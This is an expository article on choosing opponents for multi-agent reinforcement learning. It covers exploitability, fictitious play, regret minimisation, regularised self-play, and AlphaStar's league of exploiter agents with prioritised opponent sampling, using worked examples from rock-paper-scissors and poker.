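# Weak and unconventional opponents in multi-agent training populations

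## What exploitability means, and which opponents are in question

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, by trial and error in settings that contain other agents. An agent plays a game thousands or millions of times, and a learning algorithm adjusts it so that actions that led to reward become more likely. Researchers have used the method for board games, poker, video games such as StarCraft II, and cooperative tasks in which a program works with a person. The other players in training are usually copies of the agent, or a collection of agents of roughly equal strength that were trained earlier or in parallel. Researchers disagree about whether that collection should also include weak players, erratic players and players with unconventional styles. The hope is that training with them makes an agent harder to exploit, or better prepared for human partners,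 who do not behave like programs. "Exploit" has an exact meaning only in purely competitive games, so this section starts with those.

### Best responses and equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Chess, Go and two-player poker all qualify. Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful case, and this table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row:

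| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A policy (game theorists say "strategy") is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. For example, a player might choose rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response to a policy is the one that scores highest against it. Against this player, always choosing paper wins half the games and loses a quarter, for an average score of +0.25. Always choosing rock breaks even and always choosing scissors loses 0.25 on average, so always choosing paper is the best response.

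A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players choose uniformly at random. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. The value is the average score when both sides play perfectly, which is zero in rock-paper-scissors. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that equilibrium play in poker is safe but gives up winnings available against a bad opponent. Similarly, a uniform random player in rock-paper-scissors only ties on average with someone who always plays rock.

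Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, write it for the player in seat *i* as

exploitability(πᵢ) = vᵢ − uᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ))

where vᵢ is the value of the game for that seat, b(πᵢ) is the opponent's best response, and uᵢ is the average payoff to seat *i*. The rock-heavy player has exploitability 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25. Constant rock has 1, the maximum, and uniform random play has 0.

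Many games treat the two seats differently, as chess does with White and Black, so an agent needs a policy for each. The usual figure averages over both. In the notation of Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, with J for the average payoff to player 1,

expl(π) = ½ [ max J(π₁′, π₂) − min J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The maximum is over every policy π₁′ that an opponent could play from the first seat, and the minimum is over every policy π₂′ it could play from the second. The first term is what a best-responding opponent wins from the first seat, and the second is what the agent gets from the first seat when such an opponent takes the second. The value of the game cancels because one seat's gain is the other's loss, so computing exploitability doesn't require knowing that value. An exploitability of zero means the pair of policies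 is a Nash equilibrium.

### Self-play, populations and checkpoints

In self-play an agent trains against the current copy of itself, so an opponent at the right level is always available. But the agent can end up cycling through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that leans towards rock faces a copy that leans the same way, so it learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the latest opponent, but after a full cycle the agent is as exploitable as before. Rudolph and colleagues warn that in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, plain self-play can end in a maximally exploitable policy. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the same cycling as a danger for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent.

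A common remedy is to draw opponents from a wider population. It may include checkpoints (frozen copies of the agent saved at different points in its training), other agents that are still learning, and hand-written players. Murgoci and colleagues train their poker agent against three pools: a small group of highly rated past versions, a buffer of other past versions, and a fixed set of deliberately flawed players. A new version enters the first group only by replacing the lowest-rated member. This is a sensible way to keep the group strong, but it assumes that the lowest-rated member is the least useful opponent for training.

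### What a rating leaves out

Suppose four agents play one another many times. The numbers below are invented; each cell is the share of games the row agent wins.

| | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| **B** | 0.10 | – | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| **C** | 0.10 | 0.40 | – | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| **D** | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | 0.27 |

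D comes last by a wide margin but is the only agent that beats A. If D is dropped for its poor results, A wins nine in ten games against the remaining agents but keeps its one serious weakness.

The Elo system from chess hides this because it gives each player a single number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. Elo ratings for this table put D about 250 points below A and predict that D wins 19% of their games, but D wins 70%. The prediction fails because the results are non-transitive. A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A, so no ranking can be right about all three pairings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network beat a version that relied on its policy network in 70% of games, the policy version beat a program called Zen in every game,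 and Zen beat the value version in 60%. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that the system has a unique set of ratings to settle on even where its assumptions fail, so the ratings give no sign of the problem.

An agent's rating, and therefore whether it counts as weak, also depends on which other agents are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding copies of an agent inflates the rating of any agent that beats it. Adding three more copies of A to the example raises D's average from 0.27 to 0.48, ahead of B and C, though D plays exactly as before. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) extends this criticism to agents that merely perform alike, as successive checkpoints of one training run often do.

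This does not make D typical. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) acknowledges cycles in Age of Empires II, StarCraft II and Dota 2, but finds that an ordinary ranking still seems to hold for many players. In the simulated badminton of *ShuttleArena* (2026), later checkpoints usually beat earlier ones, though some policies that do well against recent opponents remain vulnerable to an older style. Most agents at the bottom of a table are probably there because they play badly and have little else to offer, but a rating is not enough to identify the exceptions.

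### Weak, erratic and off-meta opponents

Three kinds of opponent are easy to confuse. A weak opponent has a low average win rate against the population. An erratic opponent acts partly at random or changes its style without warning. An off-meta opponent plays a coherent strategy that is rare among current strong players. Gamers call the strategies currently in fashion the "meta".

The flawed poker players of Murgoci and colleagues illustrate the difference. Their "folder" folds about 95% of the time when the rules let it, so it is weak but very predictable. Their "chaos" player calls, raises or folds at random with equal probability at each turn. Another player alternates every 50 hands between a wildly aggressive style and folding everything, so it is predictable until it suddenly switches.

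Whether random play is weak depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, uniform random play is the equilibrium, so no opponent can exploit it. In Leduc poker, a six-card game used as a research test case, random play is highly exploitable, but training does not always make an agent less exploitable. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a Leduc agent with a standard learning algorithm for 100,000 games. A perfect opponent's winnings, summed over the two seats, were 4.78 against the trained agent and 4.74 against a player that chose at random.

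The standard example of an agent that is both off-meta and apparently weak comes from simulated robotics. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes earlier experiments in which one robot has to stop another from getting past. An agent trained to beat a particular opponent learned to fall over and curl into a ball. Most opponents would simply walk by, the paper notes, but the victim lost its balance. Similarly, in Go, adversaries that lose to amateurs can defeat superhuman programs. Agents like these are real counterparts of D, and a population of random players is unlikely to contain one.

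### How researchers measure exploitability

In a small game, a computer can find the exact best response to a frozen policy by walking through every position. This takes longer in larger games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, has about 9.17 × 10¹⁷ states, and examining them all at three billion a second would take ten years. Johanson and colleagues cut this to just over a day on 72 processors, mainly by reusing calculations across situations that look the same to an onlooker. They then measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The top-ranked program could lose 300 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per game to a perfect opponent. A rival that looked almost equal head to head, losing to it by only about 3, could lose 135. For scale, a strong professional aims to win 50, and a player who always folds loses 750.

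Exact figures have since become faster to compute. Rudolph and colleagues released code that takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds on each of five games, the largest of which has 27 million distinct situations as the players see them. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds fast exact calculation for longer games, where good play takes more exploration to discover. Even an exact figure does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play and a program that always resigns are equally and maximally exploitable. Johanson and colleagues likewise thought it unlikely that anyone without the full policy in advance could win 135 from the least exploitable program in their test.

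Go, StarCraft and full no-limit poker are too large for exploitability to be computed exactly, so researchers freeze the agent and train an adversary against it. Fixing one side turns the game into an ordinary single-agent learning problem, and the adversary's score serves as an estimate of the best response's score. The estimate is a lower bound, since a better adversary might score higher. Against a poker player that always calls, the adversary that Timbers and colleagues trained won 1.61 big blinds a game out of a possible 2.33, while a simple method with built-in poker knowledge won 2.31. In chess, their adversary beat an early checkpoint of an AlphaZero-style program but none of the later ones. They suspected that it had nothing to learn from because it never won a game against those. When an adversary finds no weakness, the agent may be sound or the adversary may have got stuck, and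 it is impossible to know which from the score alone.

One response is to report how much effort an attack took as well as whether it succeeded. Czempin and Gleave count how many training steps an adversary needs before it outperforms its victim. In Laser Tag, a small grid game, victims had trained by self-play for 25 million steps, and adversaries needed fewer than 15 million on average. Some victims were robust and others were not, although they differed only in their random seed, so a single successful or failed attack is poor evidence about a training method.

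*FightLadder* (2024), a set of tests built on fighting games such as Street Fighter, measures exploitability by the adversary's win rate. It recommends using the same learning algorithm and settings against every victim to keep comparisons fair. It also provides for human opponents, because a trained adversary is only as good as its algorithm. Both kinds of opponent exposed weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an adversary won 94% of the time even against agents from league training, which adds opponents built to find faults. Human players fairly consistently beat the agents it tested by using a defensive stance and well-timed low kicks.

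Some proxies take even less computation because they need no new training. Vinyals and colleagues tracked an agent's lowest win rate against all of its past versions as a sign of forgetting, and found that plain self-play produced a high Elo rating but also more forgetting. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) takes the worst result over a fixed set of reference agents. Such a score would single out equilibrium play only if the set contained every possible strategy, including mixtures. In the four-agent example, A's worst win rate is 0.90 if the set leaves out D and 0.30 if it includes D. Ratings from human play can also miss weaknesses. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated StarCraft II players, but its opponents did not know whom they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues state that these matches do not directly measure how it would fare against someone who could play it repeatedly and look for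 weaknesses.

### Games with a shared reward

Exploitability does not carry over to cooperative games, where all players receive the same reward. No player gains from a partner's mistakes, and the "worst-case opponent" would be a partner who sabotages the team and lowers its own reward too.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) illustrate the point with a simple game in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Someone who prepares for the worst partner should choose almost evenly at random among all ten levers, which guarantees about 0.1 on average whatever the partner does. This is a poor strategy when two sensible strangers could both pick the odd lever and get 0.9.

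Self-play fails for a different reason. An agent that trains with its own copy soon settles on one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, and scores a perfect 1.0. The lever it settles on varies by chance between runs, so two agents from separate runs match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. Each pair from a single run is at a Nash equilibrium, since neither partner gains by switching alone, but the game has many equilibria, and partners from different equilibria choose different levers. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because equilibrium policies from separate runs are still in equilibrium with each other.

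Hu and colleagues use the term zero-shot coordination for cooperating with a partner never met in training, without practising together first. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the joint score with a known partner. Their method, other-play, instead maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ randomly relabels whatever in the game is interchangeable. The nine equal levers are interchangeable, so under relabelling an agent that picks one of them matches its partner's choice only one time in nine. The 0.9 lever is unique and keeps its label. Other-play therefore picks it, and scores 0.9 both in training and with other-play agents from separate runs. Self-play would never choose that lever, because in training it always looks like the worse option.

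Cooperative agents are therefore measured by their score with unfamiliar partners, and how informative that score is depends on which partners are chosen. Other-play assumes a partner built for the same task, who reasons about the same symmetries, but a person may pull the third lever because three is a lucky number. Still, Hu and colleagues found that in the cooperative card game Hanabi, other-play agents scored better than self-play agents when paired with independently trained partners and, in preliminary tests, with people. But no set of test partners can replace the best response, which covers every possible opponent at once.

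There are four competing views about which opponents and partners belong in training. The first is that an agent that learns equilibrium play does not need weak opponents, because no opponent can then beat it on average. The second is that the population should be filled with opponents built to find the agent's weaknesses, however badly they do against everyone else. The third is that training should cover many ways of playing, including poor ones, because nobody knows in advance which the agent will meet. The fourth is that an agent meant to work with people should train with partners that behave like people, including by making mistakes.

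## First view: an agent that learns equilibrium play does not need weak opponents

Most supporters of the first view work on poker and other games with hidden information. They argue that an agent can only maximise its score against a particular mixture of opponents, and Rudolph and colleagues note that this mixture may be impractical to identify or may not exist. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium play avoids this problem because its guarantee holds against every opponent, including weak, erratic and off-meta players. If a learning rule reliably reaches equilibrium, nobody has to guess which opponents the agent will meet. Training against weak players could still help the agent win more from them, but it would not make the agent any safer.

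The argument needs a learning rule that does reach equilibrium. Plain self-play doesn't qualify, because it can cycle for ever.

### Fictitious play

Around 1950, George W. Brown proposed a rule that works, called fictitious play. Each player treats the record of the opponent's past play as a mixed strategy and plays the best response to it. A fictitious player therefore responds to the average of all its opponents so far, rather than only to the latest one as in plain self-play.

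Suppose two players use fictitious play in rock-paper-scissors, and both start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. They always make the same choices, so one table describes both. The second column gives the total score that each action would have earned against the opponent's whole record of moves. The last column gives the exploitability of the player's average strategy after the round.

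| Round | Rock, paper, scissors would have scored | Choice | Record afterwards (R/P/S) | Exploitability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | rock | 1/0/0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0, +1, −1 | paper | 1/1/0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1, +1, 0 | paper | 1/2/0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | −2, +1, +1 | paper | 1/3/0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −3, +1, +2 | scissors | 1/3/1 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −2, 0, +2 | scissors | 1/3/2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | −1, −1, +2 | scissors | 1/3/3 | 0.29 |
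| 8 | 0, −2, +2 | scissors | 1/3/4 | 0.25 |
| 9 | +1, −3, +2 | scissors | 1/3/5 | 0.22 |
| 10 | +2, −4, +2 | rock | 2/3/5 | 0.20 |

Before round 4, for example, the record holds one rock and two papers. Rock would have tied once and lost twice, scoring −2. Paper would have won once and tied twice, and scissors would have lost once and won twice. Both score +1, and the tie goes to paper.

The choices still cycle, in runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but the average approaches one third of each. After 100 rounds the record is 40/27/33 and the exploitability is 0.07. After 10,000 rounds it is 0.007, so reducing exploitability tenfold takes about a hundred times as many rounds. The lecture notes *Approximating the Solution* describe convergence as slow and uneven, as in round 4 here. They also advise against using the rule in a real match. Only the average converges, and anyone who knew the rule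 could predict the choice in any single round. In round 6, for example, they would play rock and win.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every finite two-player zero-sum game. Her proof tracks running totals like those in the second column for both players and bounds the gap between one player's highest total and the other's lowest. If every action of both players is a best response at least once during a stretch of *t* rounds, the gap at the end is at most 4*at*, where *a* is the largest payoff in the game. If some action is never a best response during the stretch, deleting it would change nothing, so the players are effectively playing a smaller game. Robinson assumes by induction that the theorem holds for smaller games, so the gap grows very little over such a stretch. Dividing a long match into stretches of equal length then shows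 that the gap per round shrinks to zero, so both averages approach equilibrium.

Textbooks differ on whether the players update at the same time, as in the table, or in turn. Berger points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's version differs from the modern one in this respect. Robinson's proof covers both, and taking turns seemed faster in her numerical examples.

### Old opponents and dominated strategies

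Fictitious play keeps every past opponent in the record. The opening rock still makes up a tenth of it after ten rounds, and this memory stops the player from repeating the same cycle. Weak early versions therefore take part in training without anyone having to choose them, but their share shrinks unless the rule selects them again.

The rule brings an action back only when it is the best response to the record. A strictly dominated action is never the best response, because some alternative does better whatever the opponent does. In *EMAgnet*, Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) study games with an added "forfeit" action, whose penalty is larger than any ordinary loss. In rock-paper-scissors, forfeiting would lose 2 points. A fictitious player who began by forfeiting would never do so again, and after 100 rounds forfeiting would be 1% of the record. That 1% wouldn't affect the choice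 among rock, paper and scissors, since each wins 2 points against a forfeit. For the same reason, playing against an opponent who always forfeits doesn't help an agent learn which of the three to play.

An agent with a low rating is not necessarily dominated. Agent D in the four-agent example came last but was the only one that beat A. If each side in a match picks one of the four agents, the equilibrium is to pick A 43% of the time, D 38% and B 19%, and never to pick C, although C has a much higher average than D. A player using fictitious play who started with A would switch to D in the second round. On the first view, then, a weak agent can matter, but a good learning rule will find such agents by itself.

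### Neural fictitious self-play and regret minimisation

In a large game, a computer can't list every strategy or calculate an exact best response each round. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced both steps of fictitious play with neural networks. The first network approximates a best response by learning through trial and error which actions score best against the other agents. The second approximates the average strategy by learning to imitate everything the first has done so far. In their experiments, each agent used the first network in a tenth of its games, to generate behaviour for the second to imitate, and the second network in the rest.

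The second network learns from a sample of the agent's whole history in which old and new actions are equally likely to be kept. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent actions, training diverged. With the full-history sample, the average policy reached an exploitability of 0.06 in Leduc poker, while deep Q-learning, a standard single-agent algorithm, stayed highly exploitable. In limit Texas hold'em, the method used no built-in poker knowledge and came close to the three best programs of the 2014 computer poker competition, losing to them by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

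Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) instead learns from regret. The regret for an action is how much more a player would have earned by choosing it. If a player's rock loses to paper, the regret for paper is 1, because paper would have tied, and the regret for scissors is 2, because scissors would have won. The usual rule is to play each action in proportion to its accumulated positive regret, so the player next chooses paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds. Under fictitious play, the player would switch to scissors completely. CFR tallies regret separately for each situation the player can distinguish, weighted by how likely the opponent and the cards were to lead there. As both players' average regret falls to zero, their average strategies approach equilibrium.

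CFR usually approaches equilibrium much faster than fictitious play. Rudolph and colleagues compared exact versions of both methods on abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see each other's marks and lose a turn if they choose an occupied square. After 512 iterations, exploitability was 0.29 for fictitious play, 0.016 for the original CFR and 0.0004 for a later variant. *Heads Up Limit Poker Is Solved* (2017) describes how another variant, CFR+, essentially solved two-player limit hold'em. In no-limit hold'em, where players choose how much to bet, Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* that their program Libratus beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands. These results are the best support for the first view because the programs beat or matched their opponents without training against a hand-picked set of weak or unusual players.

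### The K-best league

CFR requires a lot of computation in no-limit hold'em, which has about 10¹⁶⁴ states according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In *AlphaHoldem*, Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2022) instead trained an agent by reinforcement learning alone, in three days on one machine with eight GPUs. They rated the agent's past versions by Elo, kept the K highest-rated as training opponents and discarded the others. They wanted enough variety to prevent cycling without the extra computation of training several agents at once.

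To test the league, they trained otherwise identical agents against different opponents, with 650 million training samples each:

| Training opponents | Final Elo rating |
|---|---|
| K highest-rated past versions | 1597 |
| Current copy only | 1033 |
| Single best past version | 1024 |
| Recent past versions | 931 |
| Several agents training together | 892 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate schemes may need more data. The full AlphaHoldem agent, trained on ten times as many samples, beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 112 thousandths of a big blind per hand. It also beat four professionals by 10 thousandths, but the margin of error over those 10,000 hands was 65 thousandths, so that match is weak evidence of the agent's strength.

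These figures measure playing strength, not exploitability. *OpenHoldem* (2020) does attribute a similar agent's low exploitability to a K-best league and a better encoding of past bets. But in the four-agent example, a K-best league of three would drop D, which the equilibrium uses 38% of the time, and keep C, which it never uses.

The league also lacks a permanent record of past strategies, which is what makes convergence provable in fictitious play. Heinrich and Silver raised a related concern about an earlier poker program that trained against a small, changing set of past strategies. Replacing a member of the set is like updating the average in large steps, and in their experiments with exact calculations, exploitability plateaued when the updates had a fixed size. The K-best league is a reasonable choice for an agent that has to be strong on a small budget, but it doesn't have the guarantee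 that justifies ignoring weak opponents.

### Exact comparisons of self-play and population methods

Recent work suggests that a population may be unnecessary altogether. The alternative is regularised self-play, in which an agent plays its current copy but pays a penalty for straying from a reference policy, called the magnet. In magnetic mirror descent (MMD), the next policy is the π that maximises

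E[q(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The first term is the expected score when π chooses the action A, whose estimated value is q(A). KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the second term pulls the policy towards the magnet ρ, and the third keeps it near the current policy πₜ. The constants α and η set how strongly each applies. If the magnet is uniform random play, the second term acts much like the entropy bonus in standard algorithms, which rewards an agent for staying unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that favours rock still shifts towards paper, but the pull towards the magnet damps each swing until the cycling stops.

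Rudolph and colleagues tested whether this is enough. They compared seven algorithms on five games: Liar's Dice, and two hidden-move versions each of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex. MMD, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and a relative of PPO were general-purpose policy-gradient methods trained in self-play. Two others were population methods in a broad sense: neural fictitious self-play, and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps adding best responses to mixtures of earlier agents. The last two were ESCHER, a neural version of CFR, and Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which had earlier mastered the board game Stratego. For every algorithm and game, they tried 50 settings with three random seeds each, then reran the best five with ten new seeds each. They computed exact exploitability for all 7,000 runs, each of which lasted 10 million steps.

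The three general-purpose methods did best and were roughly equal. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly on three of the four hidden-move board games and succeeded only occasionally on the fourth. Its median exploitability across settings was between 0.99 and 1 on all four, where 1 means that a perfect opponent wins every game. Even the best tenth of its settings only reached 0.72 to 0.80. MMD scored about 0.14 and 0.20 on two of these games, though those figures are approximate and may be too low. Allowing PSRO up to 20 times as long for each best response made it worse, perhaps because fewer best responses then fit into the 10 million steps.

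Poor tuning of self-play in earlier research may be part of the explanation. The best entropy bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, while popular software libraries default to 0.01 or less. An agent with a larger bonus also faces a more random copy of itself. The learning rule therefore introduces some erratic play into training, even though the population contains no erratic agent.

Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Four of the games are similar, the population methods were the original versions rather than their many successors, and preliminary runs suggested that every algorithm was still improving after 10 million steps. The comparison is good evidence that a population isn't necessary for low exploitability in games of this size, but weaker evidence that populations are a bad idea in general.

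MMD with a fixed magnet is only guaranteed to reach a compromise between the equilibrium and the magnet, so some exploitability can remain (*NashDreamer*, 2026). In *NashPG*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead use the solution of each training round as the magnet for the next, and prove that an idealised version moves strictly closer to equilibrium every round. Their practical version matched or beat earlier methods on Leduc poker and two of the 3×3 games.

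The experiments of Maidment and colleagues bear more directly on bad play. In one of their games, an agent must walk to the rock square on a grid to play rock, and it forfeits if it runs out of time. Almost every way of moving fails, and a uniform magnet keeps pulling the agent towards all of them. On a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, one agent with a gradually weakening uniform magnet learned nothing for about 7 million steps, and another stayed highly exploitable throughout. An agent whose magnet was a moving average of its own past networks converged within 2 million steps. Such an average fades out hopeless behaviour but retains the strategies that the agent has recently cycled through. The experiment shows that forcing bad play into training can hinder learning when most possible play is bad. It doesn't prove that separate weak opponents would do the same harm, because it concerned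 only the actions of an agent and its copy.

Memory of past play doesn't help in every game. In *GARIP* (2026), a moving reference policy made agents harder to exploit in games where plain self-play cycled. In a board game where plain self-play did not cycle, agents trained that way were the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained adversary won only 25% of games against them.

### Where the guarantee runs out

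Robinson's theorem assumes exact best responses, which neural networks don't provide. But later theory allows for approximate best responses, and Heinrich and Silver tested their effect by adding random errors to exact ones. The strategies kept improving at every noise level they tried, although more noise made them more exploitable.

A more serious problem is that a learning agent improves mainly in positions it reaches, while an exact best response takes every position into account. Two strong copies may almost never reach the positions that a strange opponent would create, so nothing corrects bad play there. *Student of Games* (2021) notes that in games with hidden information, standard self-play is not guaranteed to become less exploitable with more training. Yu and colleagues say that R-NaD's convergence guarantee does not carry over to its neural version, and they list no such guarantee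 for their own practical algorithm.

Results from larger games suggest that this matters. In the fighting-game tests in *Reinforcement Learning*, adversaries won between 88% and 97% of games, depending on the side they played, and did about as well against PSRO agents as against league-trained ones. The study concludes that none of the agents was close to equilibrium. In *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 3×3 board was the largest version of Dark Hex for which exact exploitability was feasible to compute. Exact measurements are thus limited to much smaller games, so the best evidence for the first view comes from games where coverage is easiest.

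Poker programs have also had gaps in their strategies. Zhao and colleagues explain that Slumbot computes its strategy in advance for a simplified game, so opponents can make bets that the simplified game leaves out. *Super-Human AI for Strategic Reasoning* (Sandholm, 2017) reports that Libratus moved closer to equilibrium during play by fixing holes its opponents had found. Unusual opponents helped even a program built around equilibrium, because they showed where its approximation was poor.

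Supporters of the view can answer that these are failures of approximation, which a better approximation would fix. A designer who adds odd opponents by hand covers only the ones they thought of. Random play isn't an easy fix either. ESCHER gathers its data with uniformly random behaviour, which Rudolph and colleagues say makes it hard to reach the positions that matter. It was uncompetitive in all five of their games, though possibly for other reasons too. They add that low exploitability usually means reliable wins in practice, even when it isn't zero. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) makes a similar point about Stratego, where regularised methods play very well in a form the original theory did not cover. This reply is strong in two-player zero-sum games, provided someone then attacks the finished agent to check how good the approximation is.

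With three players, even perfect equilibrium play loses its guarantee. Suppose three people each call heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them 1 point. Everyone calling heads is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would lose 2 points. Everyone calling tails is another. An agent that learned the first and joins two players who learned the second loses 2 points every round, although all three are playing equilibrium policies. Calling at random reduces the average loss to 1 point, and no policy can guarantee better. Supporters of this view can point to Pluribus, a multiplayer poker program that Zhao and colleagues describe as superhuman and similar in method to Libratus. The method works well in poker, but that doesn't restore the guarantee for other games.

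When agents share a reward, equilibrium play can fall short of good play for another reason. Heinrich and Silver note that fictitious play also converges in cooperative games. But in the lever game, two fictitious players who happen to start on the same 1-point lever will always choose it, so they have the same trouble with partners from other runs as self-play agents do. More training can't help, because they are at an equilibrium from the first round.

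## Second view: train against opponents built to find weaknesses

Supporters of the second view agree that an agent at the bottom of the rankings can matter, but they doubt that a general learning rule will find it in a large game. An agent learns by making small changes to its current strategy, and a strategy that would beat it may do badly until an agent has practised it for a long time. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft II agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries building flying units, it wins less often at first because it can't yet use them well, so it stops building them. Its copies do the same, so no opponent in self-play attacks from the air, and the agent never learns to defend against air attacks.

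The proposed remedy is to train some opponents solely to expose other agents' weaknesses. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares them to a friend who helps a StarCraft player practise by playing whatever exposes the player's flaws, rather than trying to beat everyone. Such an opponent, called an exploiter, may have a poor rating because it loses to most other agents, but it is useful because it has learned to beat one particular agent or population. A player that acts at random may have an equally poor rating, but it hasn't learned to exploit the agent's weaknesses.

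### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II players gather resources, build an army and fight, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. AlphaStar began by imitating 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. The resulting policy ranked above 84% of players and could build every unit in the game.

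DeepMind then trained twelve agents in parallel for 44 days, all starting from imitation policies. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main agents were the ones that would eventually play people. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of each agent as a new player in a shared pool, called the league, which grew to almost 900 players. The three types of agent followed different rules:

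| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponents** | Current main agents and all frozen players | Current main agents, or their past versions if it is losing badly | All frozen players |
| **When the system saves a copy** | Every 2 billion steps | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | When it beats every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
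| **Reset to the imitation policy** | Never | After every saved copy | After a saved copy, with 25% probability |

At AlphaStar's training speed of about 50,000 steps a second, 4 billion steps took roughly 22 hours.

A main agent played 35% of its games in self-play and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The other 15% were against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that it could no longer beat. If there were no such opponents, it used those games for more self-play.

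A newly reset main exploiter usually can't beat a main agent that has trained for weeks, and it learns little from losing every game. So if it won fewer than 20% of its games against the current main agents, it played half of its games against their earlier versions. League exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Their own play didn't have to be sound, because no main exploiter trained against league exploiters.

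The resets kept the exploiters varied. An exploiter that has found a winning trick tends to keep using it, but a reset returns it to a broad repertoire of human strategies. The system also penalised agents for straying too far from the imitation policy, which makes strategies that people use easier to find and untried ones harder to find.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

An agent that draws its opponents evenly from the league, as in fictitious play, wastes many games on players that it almost always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP), which weights each opponent by how much trouble it causes. If the learner beats opponent B with probability x_B, the chance of drawing B is

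P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over every opponent C in the pool. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near the learner's own level.

Suppose the pool has three opponents and p is 2:

| Opponent | Learner's win probability | (1 − x)² | Share of games | x(1 − x) | Share of games |
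|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.0099 | 2% |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.25 | 34% | 0.25 | 53% |
| Z | 0.30 | 0.49 | 66% | 0.21 | 45% |

With the usual weighting, the learner plays X in about one game in 7,400. If the learner forgets how to defend against X, and its chance of beating X falls from 0.99 to 0.60, X's weight rises to 0.16 and its share of games to about 18%, even though X plays as before.

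X would still get 18% even if it lost every game to Y and Z, because the calculation doesn't use those results. In the four-agent example, this rule would give D 96% of A's games, whereas a K-best league of three would discard D. PFSP therefore assigns almost no games to harmless weak agents but returns to a weak agent as soon as it becomes a threat.

This only works if the win probabilities are up to date. If X is played in only one game in 7,400, training games alone would take a long time to show that X had become dangerous. AlphaStar's system kept re-estimating the results between players, partly from evaluation matches run on separate machines.

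The x(1 − x) weighting is for learners that would otherwise lose too often. Main exploiters used it against past versions of the main agents, and main agents used it when they were struggling. An opponent that beats the learner 99% of the time gets nearly the maximum weight under (1 − x)², but very little under x(1 − x).

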